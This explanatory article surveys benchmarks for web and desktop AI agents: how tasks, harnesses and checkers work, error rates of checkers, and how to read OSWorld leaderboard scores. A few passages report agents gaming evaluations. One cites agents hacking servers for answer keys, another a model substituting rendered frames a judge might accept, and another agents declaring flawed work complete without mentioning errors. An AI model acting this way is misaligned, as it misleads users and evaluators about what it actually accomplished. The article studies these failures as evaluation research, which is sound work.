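# Benchmarks for web and desktop agents: long tasks, ambiguous goals and conflicting preferences

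## What web and desktop agents are and how they are tested

Web and desktop agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. A person types a request in ordinary language, and the agent opens pages, clicks, types, runs code and reads the screen until it judges the task finished. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent did each one correctly.

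The meaning of a benchmark score depends heavily on how researchers set up the test, so it helps to follow one small task from start to finish.

### One task, step by step

Suppose the request is "Move Thursday's budget review to Friday at 3 p.m." The agent is an AI model working inside a harness, the software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. The harness sends the model the request and the current view of the calendar. The model replies with an action, in this case clicking Thursday's entry. The harness performs the click, captures the new view and sends it back. An event window is now open, so the model clicks the date field, picks Friday, sets the time and presses Save, one action per turn. Each turn of observing and acting is one step. Once the calendar shows the review on Friday, the model issues a special action that ends the run.

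*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, as do several other groups. At time $t$ the computer is in some state $s_t$. The model receives an observation $o_t$ and produces an action $a_t$, and the computer moves to the next state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. A reward function scores the result at the end. The process is "partially observable" because the observation may show only part of the state. For example, the screen might show one week of one person's calendar, but a clash in somebody else's calendar is still part of the state even if the agent never looks at it.

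The agent's view can take several forms. A screenshot shows what a person would see, and a model working from one has to give a position in pixels, as in click(300, 540). The page structure, or DOM, is the nested tree of elements from which the browser draws the page. It is complete but very long. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) measured pages on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage internal requests, at 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), even after basic cleaning. The accessibility tree is a shorter version that keeps the role, text and properties of each useful element. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) numbered every element in it, so a model could press a shop's "Add to Cart" button by naming element 1582 instead of estimating its position. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used a hybrid, a screenshot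 with numbered boxes drawn on it.

Actions vary just as much. The simplest are clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. In OSWorld the model writes these as short pieces of Python, so one step can contain a loop with many clicks. Other harnesses give the model a command line, or a tool such as the calendar's programming interface, which it could use to move the budget review in a single command without opening the calendar page.

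Between steps, the model retains only what the harness sends it again. He et al. included the three latest page views and all earlier thoughts and actions, because they thought too many old pages might confuse the model.

In OSWorld, an agent ends a task with the action DONE, or with FAIL if it judges the task impossible. A third action, WAIT, lets a slow program catch up. In WebVoyager, the agent ends the run with ANSWER, which returns some text to the user. DONE, FAIL and ANSWER record only the agent's own opinion, so a benchmark needs an independent way to check whether the task was completed.

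### The parts of a benchmark

To turn the calendar request into a benchmark task, somebody has to fix the following:

- the instruction, which is the sentence that the agent receives;
- the starting state, here a calendar with the review on Thursday, and perhaps a "budget preview" beside it to catch a careless reader;
- the environment, meaning the computer, websites, files and accounts in which the agent acts;
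- the harness;
- the step limit, after which the run ends regardless (15 steps in both WebVoyager and the original OSWorld);
- the checker, which is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent did the task correctly.

The checker here could be a short program that searches the calendar's database for the review on Friday at 3 p.m. It should also check that the review is no longer on Thursday, or an agent that copied the meeting instead of moving it would pass.

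An agent's score depends a good deal on the harness, though people tend to attribute it to the model alone. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for Claude Sonnet 4 in two harnesses on the same 300 live-web tasks. The model succeeded on 40.0% of tasks in Browser-Use, at a cost of $1,577, and on 36.7% in SeeAct, at a cost of $246. The difference in accuracy amounts to ten tasks and could be luck, but the sixfold difference in cost is less likely to be.

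A single instruction in the prompt can change an agent's score. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Removing the instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%, but lowered the share of impossible tasks it recognised from 77.78% to 44.44%. Drouin and colleagues later reported a 25.4% success rate for a GPT-4 agent on the same benchmark, which they attribute to the richer observations and actions of their own software, BrowserGym.

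### A short history, 2017 to 2024

This part is history, and the scores in it are those of their day.

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents did web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. MiniWoB came from that platform. It is a collection of toy pages, each 160 by 210 pixels, with tasks such as ticking the right checkboxes. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) extended it into MiniWoB++, adding longer tasks, layouts that changed between runs, and instructions that used a synonym for the label on the page. An agent earned +1 for success and −1 for anything else.

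Tests on toy pages did not show whether an agent could handle a real website, where a page may hold a thousand elements. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses 137 real sites. Crowd workers proposed tasks and demonstrated them while a recording tool saved every page along the way. The final set has 2,350 tasks. The model must predict the demonstrator's next action from the saved page. On held-out tasks, the model that was best at single steps got 52.0% of them right, but it got every step right in only 5.2% of tasks.

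WebArena appeared a month after Mind2Web and gave agents working websites to act on. Zhou and colleagues used open-source software to build a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. They filled these with data from real sites of the same kind and added resources such as a map and a copy of Wikipedia. WebArena scores its 812 tasks by outcome, so an agent can take any route to the result. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample of them.

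Four more benchmarks followed in 2024. WebVoyager tested agents on 643 tasks across 15 live websites, including Amazon and Google Flights. Live pages change, and only 22.3% of the tasks had an answer stable enough to write down in advance. He et al. therefore had people judge each run from its screenshots and actions. GPT-4V's judgments matched theirs 85.3% of the time. Their agent succeeded on 59.1% of the tasks.

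WorkArena extended testing to enterprise software, with 33 kinds of task on ServiceNow and 19,912 variants of them. Some include forms with up to 26 fields. The agent receives each goal through a chat window and can reply, but it would have little reason to, because Drouin and colleagues put all the necessary information in the goal.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software firm, with servers for code, files, project tracking and chat, and language models playing the staff. Some of the 175 tasks require the agent to message a colleague for information missing from the task description. Each task is scored at checkpoints, so agents can get partial credit for unfinished work. The strongest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully completed 30.3% of the tasks.

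### The original OSWorld

OSWorld, the remaining 2024 benchmark, tests agents across the whole desktop instead of only in a browser. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), which built on OSWorld, describes it as one of the first benchmarks to use a real operating system. It also notes that OSWorld's tasks are mostly on Linux, while Windows has 73% of the market.

Each task runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A configuration file specifies the saved snapshot to restore, the files to download and the programs to open, so the agent often starts partway through some work, as a person asking for help usually would. The agent then uses the mouse and keyboard. When it stops, the system tidies up, for instance by saving an open file. One function then extracts the relevant evidence, and another compares it with what the task required. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the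 evidence is the browser's cookie data.

This kind of checking takes a lot of work. The 369 tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions, and nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the whole set. The set includes 101 tasks that involve several applications and another 30 that are impossible by design, because they call for features that a program has dropped or never had. The correct response to those 30 tasks is FAIL.

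Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt the tasks without having seen them or used the software before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes per task. The best model, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree, completed 12.24%. No model working from screenshots alone got past 6%. The gap was wider on tasks that involved several applications, where people completed 73.27% and no model reached 8%. Models misjudged where to click, repeated themselves, and got stuck when an unexpected window appeared.

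The 72.36% figure is the score of capable newcomers and should not be treated as a ceiling. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a repaired version of the test by June 2026.

### Realism against repeatability

These benchmarks rely on four main kinds of environment, and every one of them gives something up.

| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
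| Recorded pages (Mind2Web) | Real pages, but the agent cannot leave the recorded path | Complete | The recording stays fixed while the real site moves on |
| Self-hosted copies (WebArena) | Working sites, few in number and unusually tidy | High, with a reset before each run | None until somebody changes the copy |
| Virtual machines (OSWorld) | A full desktop with real programs | High, from snapshots | Only where a task depends on an outside service |
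| Live websites (WebVoyager) | Real sites, with their pop-ups and delays | Low | Continuous |

WorkArena falls between the second and fourth rows. It runs on the vendor's own cloud, so agents use the real product, which the vendor can update at any time. Drouin and colleagues wrote a scripted solution for every task, partly to spot tasks that an update had broken.

Websites change quickly enough to affect benchmark tasks written for them. *WebCanvas* (2024) reports that 96 of 780 Mind2Web tasks had expired when they were retried on the live web about a year after release, even though the selection excluded tasks tied to particular dates. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, sampled 650 of the original tasks a year later and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution. This second figure covers more than expired tasks, so the two don't show a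 trend.

Live sites cause other problems besides expired tasks. Sites block software that looks like a bot, and two groups that test in different months face different pages. They may also run different tasks. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, list competing agents' WebVoyager scores on 595 tasks, where the original had 643, and warn that evaluation protocols differ between sources. Tasks on live pages can also be easy. Xue and colleagues wrote a crude agent that typed a query into Google and opened a result, and it solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks.

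Self-hosted copies avoid most of this, but they are too clean. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, argue that such sites lack pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, so tests on them make agents look more robust than they are. They instead generate websites automatically and add those nuisances. A copy also has only one fixed design. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, rebuilt three sites in six versions each, modelled on different eras of the web, and kept the tasks and data the same. Among the open-source agents they tested, those that worked from images were more vulnerable to the changes, and text-based agents became brittle after training on only one version.

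*WebChoreArena* (2025) offers a rough estimate of how much the tidiness of simulated sites inflates scores. GPT-5 completed 48.3% of that benchmark's tasks on simulated sites and 31.4% of 70 chores on real ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 36.8% and 24.3%. The real chores were different tasks, though, and may simply have been harder. The models ranked in the same order on both, which is some evidence that simulated sites can be used to rank them.

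Virtual machines come closest to being both realistic and repeatable, as long as the task doesn't depend on anything outside the machine. Eight of OSWorld's tasks use Google Drive, for example, and the project page allows testers to leave them out because network problems can stop them from starting properly.

### The tasks that benchmarks leave out

Benchmark builders discarded unclear tasks as well as dead ones. Xue and colleagues filtered out instructions with several possible interpretations. *WebCanvas*, which presents a live version of Mind2Web, dropped 142 of its 780 tasks because the definition was ambiguous or it was unclear what to check. Drouin and colleagues designed their goals to be unambiguous, and Xu and colleagues mostly chose tasks with well-defined goals and success criteria. These choices made sense because a checker needs a definite result to look for.

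Requests from real people are often looser than that. The user with the calendar might well have typed "push the budget review back a bit," which could mean later on Thursday, Friday morning or next week. Five other people may also have the meeting in their calendars. One of them leaves at three on Fridays, and none of them asked the agent for anything. No single entry in the calendar's database is the right answer until someone has asked a clarifying question or weighed the attendees' schedules against each other.

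Can a benchmark score an agent fairly on a request like that? Where it can't, how well do high scores on clear requests predict what the agent will do with a real calendar that involves other people?

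## How a benchmark decides that a task was completed

Checkers can go wrong even on a clear request, such as the original instruction to move Thursday's budget review to Friday at 3 p.m. The checker could read the agent's closing message, query the calendar's database or check the screenshots of the run, and each of these can lead to a wrong verdict. The error can be a false pass, which credits work the user would reject, or a false failure, which marks down work the user would accept.

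### Five kinds of checker

The simplest checker compares the agent's final text with a reference answer. It suits questions, such as which day a review falls on, but it tends to fail correct answers that don't match the reference closely enough. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a WebArena run in which the agent had to find the single-book recommendations among the top ten posts in a books forum. The agent correctly listed all five, but the checker failed it. This kind of checker can also pass an agent that got the answer without doing the task. For example, an agent with web access may find a published copy of the benchmark's answers. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI security incident as evidence that strong agents can hack outside servers to obtain an answer key.

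OSWorld and WorkArena use state checkers, which inspect what the agent has changed, regardless of what it reports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that OSWorld doesn't penalise a model for reaching the target state through unexpected or unintended actions. This is mostly an advantage, because many tasks, such as moving a meeting, can be done in several ways. But a state checker tests only the conditions that someone thought to write down. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the checker tests only the waypoints, a driving route through the same places passes. Someone who notices this loophole can close it by adding the mode of travel to the conditions.

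A state checker can also miss damage elsewhere on the computer. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent could push a code repository to a server as requested but leak a secret key stored in one of the repository's files. The benchmark records such side effects in a separate safety report that doesn't affect the completion score. Conversely, a rigid state checker may reject a correct document because of a harmless formatting difference.

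Mind2Web compares the agent's actions with those of a human demonstrator, so it wrongly fails agents that complete the task another way. If the demonstrator rescheduled a meeting by dragging it to Friday, an agent that opens the meeting and edits the date fails. The method can also give too much credit, because the agent sees the correct next page from the recording after every step, even when it made a mistake. It can therefore earn credit for later steps that it would never have reached by itself.

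Some results are too open-ended for a fixed rule, such as whether an email suits its context or an edited photo looks right, so benchmarks often use a language model to grade them. WebVoyager used GPT-4V, and newer judges agree with people more often, at least on narrower questions. *OSWorld 2.0* compared four judge models with human labels on three states from each of 20 tasks. The models agreed with people on 93.0% to 98.5% of the checkpoints, the individual conditions that finished work must meet, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. Two of the others were sometimes stricter than the human annotators, which produces false failures, and the judges were less reliable overall on images than on text. False passes typically occur when work looks right but isn't. For example, GPT-5.5 once replaced a required slide transition with a series of rendered frames, which a judge that saw only screenshots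 might well accept.

Human judges handle unusual routes and formats best, so researchers measure the other checkers against them. But they are slow. Wang and colleagues' annotators, who labelled every step of each run, needed between 5 and 20 hours per task. Human judges also disagree at times. Two annotators working separately agreed almost perfectly on the aim of each step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.987 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but agreed less on whether that aim was achievable, with a kappa of 0.847. A tired judge can miss one wrong digit in a form, and no judge can confirm that a file was saved if the recording doesn't show it.

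### How often a recorded failure is wrong

Dong and colleagues tried to measure false failures by checking whether the agent had really failed in 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including all 74 for which the models' labels differed on the verdict or the cause of the failure.

The audit found 23 wrong verdicts, or 15.3% of those it checked (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task and the checker rejected it. The other seven came from broken tasks that the agent had no fair chance of finishing. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery information.

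| Benchmark | What the checker inspects | Failures audited | False failures | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its programs | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, page address, page state | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (WebArena-style tasks that need images) | The same, plus visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 |
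| AssistantBench (questions about the open web) | Answer text against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The pattern makes sense because WorkArena's checker, in which the audit found no errors, reads structured records, where a field either holds the right value or doesn't. AssistantBench depends on the live web, and its broken tasks came from things like defunct search engines and CAPTCHAs. Xue and colleagues found the same kind of decay in Mind2Web. The samples are small, though, and zero errors in 24 runs is compatible with a true error rate as high as about one in seven.

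In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 10.7% of recorded failures were really successes. At that rate, a benchmark that reports 40% success would have a true success rate of about 46%, assuming no failures were recorded as successes. The audit couldn't measure how often that happens because it sampled only recorded failures, and any such errors would lower the true rate.

### Binary completion and partial score

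Everything so far treats the verdict as a simple pass or fail. For a task that takes an hour or more, that discards a lot of information, so newer benchmarks split the task into checkpoints. Say that task $i$ has checkpoints with weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and that $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the agent met checkpoint $j$ and 0 if it didn't. The agent's score on the task is

$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

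and over $N$ tasks there are two ways to add up:

$$\text{partial score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{binary completion} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

*RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar software to improve themselves, explains how to calculate two scores for OSWorld 2.0. The partial score is the average credit per task, and binary completion is the percentage of tasks on which the agent met every checkpoint.

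Suppose the task is to move a budget review from Thursday to Friday at 3 p.m. A benchmark could give 70% of the credit for a review at the new time and 30% for no review on Thursday. An agent that copies the meeting instead of moving it would score 70% with partial credit, but zero if the benchmark requires both checkpoints. The user would probably consider the task failed, because the calendar now has two budget reviews.

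The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *OSWorld 2.0* reports June results in which GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Both models were allowed several tool calls per step.

### The scoring rules of OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 uses binary completion as its main measure, so each of its 108 tasks counts as either completed or not. Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. When a run ends, the checker compares the final state with all the checkpoints in no fixed order, so the agent can take its own route. Program code decides most checkpoints. Language models decide the rest, which carry 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. The models answer yes-or-no questions from a checklist instead of giving an overall score.

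Judge errors hardly affect the partial score, because the judge decides so small a share of it. A judge that got 7% of its decisions wrong would shift the average by less than one point. Errors affect binary completion more, because a single mistaken "no" marks a finished task as unfinished.

The team also looked for false passes and false failures. To find false passes, like the walking-route example, they had coding agents write adversarial tests, reviewed the tasks by hand, and read through agents' runs for shortcuts. To find false failures, they looked for acceptable work that the checker had scored too low. If they could define the range of valid results, they loosened the check. Otherwise they made the instruction more specific or dropped the task.

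### Where the missing points fall

On December 5, 2026, Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning effort led the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, hosted by the data company Snorkel AI, with 44.33% binary completion and a 77.67% partial score.

Suppose that every checkpoint passed or failed independently, each with a 77.67% chance of passing. The chance of meeting all 27 checkpoints of an average task would then be

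$$0.7767^{27} \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. The agent would hardly ever finish anything. In fact it finished 44% of the tasks, so its failures must be bunched together in some tasks and absent from others. This doesn't hinge on the number 27. Tasks vary in length and their checkpoints vary in weight, but even if every task had only five checkpoints, independence would predict 28%.

The size of the bunching follows from simple arithmetic. The finished tasks contribute 44.33 points to the partial score. The remaining 33.34 points must come from the other 55.67% of tasks, so the average credit on an unfinished task is

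$$\frac{77.67 - 44.33}{100 - 44.33} \approx 60\%$$

This agent completes somewhat under half of its tasks and gets the rest only 60% right on average, which together give a score of about three-quarters. For Claude Opus 4.8, the leader in June, the same calculation gives 43% on unfinished tasks. On these figures, the newer model finishes more tasks and gets further with those it doesn't finish, though the two runs may have used different versions of the benchmark.

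Failures can cluster within tasks for at least two reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, and checkpoints within a task depend on each other. For example, an agent that misreads the amount on a receipt may fail both the checkpoint for that line of the expense claim and the checkpoint for the total.

The 44.33% can't be a simple fraction of 108 tasks, because 48 completed tasks would give 44.44% and 47 would give 43.52%. Completing 43 out of 97 gives 44.33%, so the run may have left some tasks unscored, although an average over many runs could also produce the figure. The leaderboard lists a second run of Claude Opus 5 with the same effort setting and the same batching of tool calls, at 31.43% and 68.31%, and doesn't explain the difference.

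### Reading a headline figure

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is not directly comparable with the 44.33% at the top of the leaderboard. It comes from the benchmark's August release, on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent*, which used the same subset, reports that it contains 82 tasks. The 72.6% is also the highest score OpenAI obtained at any effort setting.

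The fair comparison is with Claude Opus 5's 70.2% on the same subset, reported in OpenAI's own table. Each of the 82 tasks is worth 1.2 points, so the 2.4-point gap amounts to full credit on two tasks, and one broken task can account for half of it. *RSIAgent* reports that one of the 82 tasks failed during setup and was scored as zero.

OpenAI gives no binary completion rate for GPT-6 Astra, and its partial score shows only that the rate is between 0% and 72.6%. Systems with similar partial scores offer a rough guide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the older Claude Fable 5 had a partial score of 72.9% and completed 36.1% of tasks. One of the leaderboard's runs of Claude Opus 5, at a lower effort setting, had a partial score of 73.11% and completed 33.33%. Steel.dev, which tracks published agent results, lists Sai, an agent from the company Simular, with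 a partial score of 73.0% and a completion rate of 28.25%. GPT-6 Astra probably completes about a third of the tasks, unless the offline subset is unusual.

The table below lists the main recent results, all from late summer 2026 or later. The details in the last two columns matter as much as the scores.

| System | Partial score | Binary completion | Tasks and version | How the run was made | Source |
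|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | All tasks, August release with extra fixes | Average of five runs, default step limit of 500 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.67% | 44.33% | Version not stated | Maximum effort, several tool calls per step | *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% | All tasks, August release with extra fixes | Same as for Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |
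| Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Version not stated | Simular's own agent | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | Offline subset, August release | Best result at any effort | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Not given | Offline subset, August release | Maximum effort | Steel.dev |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 69.56% | 39.25% | Version not stated | Maximum effort, several tool calls per step | *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard |
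| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not given | Offline subset, August release | Best of three runs in Google's harness, 500 steps | Steel.dev |

Steel.dev worked out the GPT-6.1 Sol figure from OpenAI's statement that the model scored 2.1 points below GPT-6 Astra. Neither Steel.dev nor the official leaderboard lists a result for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

At maximum effort, the partial scores for Claude Opus 5 range from 68.31% to 77.67% across these sources, a wider spread than between the top and bottom rows of the table. Part of this spread comes from changes to the test. Steel.dev lists an earlier figure of 70.6% from Anthropic for the same model, also an average of five runs with 500 steps and the same model as grader. The score rose to 75.4% when Anthropic re-ran it on the August tasks, with later corrections by the benchmark's creators and some fixes to task setup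 and grading that Anthropic had reported to them. Most of those 4.8 points probably reflect broken tasks and false failures in the earlier version, since the model hadn't changed. Anthropic warns that the new results aren't directly comparable with those on earlier releases, and OpenAI states that its table uses the official settings for Claude instead of Anthropic's modified ones.

OSWorld 2.0 anticipates this by fixing the versions of the tasks, websites, code and machine images in each release, and it says that results should only be compared within one release. By that rule, the table's ranking of Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra means very little.

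### Scoring subgoals along the way

OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints still describe the finished result, while OSWorld-Pro, which Wang and colleagues at Nvidia released in September 2026, scores the steps leading to it. It has 305 tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. Of the tasks, 109 need at least four applications, 117 use programs that other benchmarks neglect, and 79 run on less common versions of Linux or its desktop.

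A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the whole run with its screenshots. For each step, it identifies the subgoal the agent was pursuing and judges whether that subgoal was feasible and whether the step advanced or completed it. A subgoal counts as done if at least one step completed it. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal.

This catches some things that a state checker misses. A subgoal such as "choose walking as the mode of travel" would have exposed the driving route. It also distinguishes an agent that fails at the first subgoal from one that fails at the ninth, which look the same if neither produces a final file. It also records wasted steps, as when Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

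Subgoals still have some of the problems of reference paths. Each subgoal is tied to a particular application, so an agent that gets the right result with a short script might fail subgoals it didn't need to complete. The "at least one step" rule could also credit a subgoal that the agent later undid.

The score depends most on whether each subgoal was eventually completed, and the judge matched the human labels on this 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at recognising infeasible subgoals, marking only 5.1% of subgoals as infeasible where people marked 15.3%. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using the human labels for feasibility when they compute the headline score.

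| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |

The top and bottom rows differ by three points, or about nine tasks. One wrong label can change the verdict on a whole task, so a judge that errs on 6% of subgoals may err on a larger share of tasks. The order of these five models is therefore close to meaningless. The second column is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most subgoals of the five but the fewest whole tasks. It often failed only a subgoal or two in an otherwise good run, while Claude Opus 5 tends either to finish a task or to fail a large part of it. Dependence between subgoals helps explain Claude Opus 5's pattern, since an agent that gets stuck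 early can't reach later subgoals.

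## Whether agents can now operate the interface

An agent asked to move Thursday's budget review to Friday can fail because it can't work the date picker or because it moves the wrong meeting. The first failure shows a lack of skill with the interface and the second shows poor judgement, but a benchmark usually scores both as zero. To measure interface skill alone, a test needs tasks in which the right result is clear and the only difficulty is reading the screen and acting on it.

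### Office work from screenshots alone

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test that comes close to this. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models, wrote 52 tasks for the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. It planned to build a benchmark, but the best models scored so highly that in December it published its findings instead.

Each task gives the agent a short brief and some Office files in a real OneDrive folder. In one illustrative example, the agent has to fill in a missing total in cell C5 of a spreadsheet and save the file. It clicks the cell, types 200 and presses Enter. A fixed program then checks that C5 in the saved file shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed. The program gives partial credit item by item, and the grading doesn't use a language model.

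The agent sees only screenshots, with no document text, accessibility tree or direct access to the files. Office for the web also draws much of its interface on a canvas, an area the browser displays as an image, so the agent can't read a spreadsheet from the page's source code. It has to look at the cells and click on them. Most tasks allow 120 turns.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% at maximum effort, counting partial credit. Opus scored 100% on 50 of the 52 tasks. Its overall score implies that it earned roughly half marks on the other two, which ask the agent to follow a drawn line. The same two tasks account for more than 90% of the points that Astra lost. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, including revising them until a model failed, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

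An audit of why seven models lost points found that misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of the losses, depending on the model. Five of the models, including Opus and Terra, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

One plausible reason reading errors have outlasted clicking errors is that wrong clicks are easier to notice and correct. If an agent clicks the wrong cell, the next screenshot shows the wrong cell selected, and the agent can try again. But if it reads 3,180 as 3,130 and types that into a report, nothing on the screen looks wrong afterwards. Agents still miss some targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a screen, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026), a Chinese report on the model's release. If every such miss were final, an agent that had to click dozens of times would rarely finish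 a task.

Agents seldom report the errors that remain in their work. Each model had instructions to finish once it believed the work was complete. Agents lost points on 400 of the attempts they finished, and in 349 of those they said the job was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. Most of those attempts probably came from weaker models, since the leaders lost so few points. Running the task again has limited benefit, because for four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

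### OSWorld-Verified and the rise to 90%

OSWorld covers a much wider range of software than Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which all come from one company. The scores on its repaired version show how quickly agents learned to use that software.

XLANG Lab, which built OSWorld, announced the repair in July 2025 in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*. The lab had collected about 300 reported problems, and a team of around ten people spent two months on them. Some tasks had broken because websites changed. One relied on a CSV export that speedtest.net had since removed. Others could fail before the agent did anything. In a task about pasting a screenshot at the cursor, the setup script pressed the down arrow eight times to place the cursor, which worked only if the word processor had finished loading. Some checkers also rejected good work, as in a task to double-space two paragraphs, where an agent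 could reasonably either change the empty line between them or leave it alone.

The team mostly changed the checkers and left the tasks alone, to keep new scores as comparable as possible with earlier ones. It also began running other groups' agents itself, on a common cloud platform. The figures below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of those official results. A "code tool" is a separate channel through which the harness lets the agent run code.

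| Best result by | Single model, no code tool | Agent with a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | 43.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 60.8% (CoACT-1) |
| End of October 2025 | 62.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 69.9% (Agent S3, choosing among ten runs) |
| End of January 2026 | 63.3% (Kimi K2.5) | 72.6% (Agent S3, choosing among ten runs) |
| End of April 2026 | 80.4% (Holo3) | 78.3% (OpenAPA) |
| Early August 2026 | 86.0% (Claude Fable 5) | 90.2% (Intelligence Indeed) |

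The 90.2% is the highest score on the official list, almost seven points above the 83.4% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.8. Companies have not reported higher scores themselves. The top score on Steel.dev's list of mostly self-reported results, updated in October, is 86.1%, for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

The scores in the two columns have also moved closer together, as models that work mainly through the screen have caught up considerably. Systems with a code tool led by 17 points in the summer of 2025 and by about four a year later. The systems differ in other ways, so neither gap can be attributed to the code tool alone.

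Some of the rise since 2024 comes from easier conditions. The original agents could take up to 15 steps per task, and the top entries can now take 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with the 15-step limit and 62.9% with the 100-step limit. The harness also affects scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the official run and 78.5% in Anthropic's own revised harness.

### What the OSWorld tasks require

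Epoch AI examined the main version of OSWorld to see what a high score would mean. It did so some time after the July 2025 repair, when the best agents scored almost 70%. One reviewer classified all 361 tasks (the set that excludes Google Drive tasks), and a second checked a random sample.

The tasks are realistic but small. An earlier analysis cited by Epoch AI found a median of six actions per task, such as clicks and text entries, and only about 12% of tasks need more than 20. A typical task is to fill the background of an open image with green.

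About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window where a user types commands. In one, the user's word processor has frozen and they ask for help closing it from the command line. In another 30% of the tasks, a script can replace much of the clicking. For example, a few lines of Python can fill every blank cell in a range with the value above it. Agents sometimes use scripts even when they have no code tool. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python spreadsheet packages in a harness without one. The "no code tool" column in the table therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent only pointed and clicked.

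Epoch AI's shares allow a rough worst-case estimate of interface skill. Suppose that an agent passes every task in the 45% that it can do largely by terminal or script. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% would then require it to pass

$$\frac{86.0 - 45}{100 - 45} \approx 75\%$$

of the remaining tasks, which do need the interface. If it failed some of the scriptable tasks, it must have passed more of the others. Claude Sonnet 4's 43.9% in 2025 gives no such assurance, because the scriptable tasks alone could have supplied all of it.

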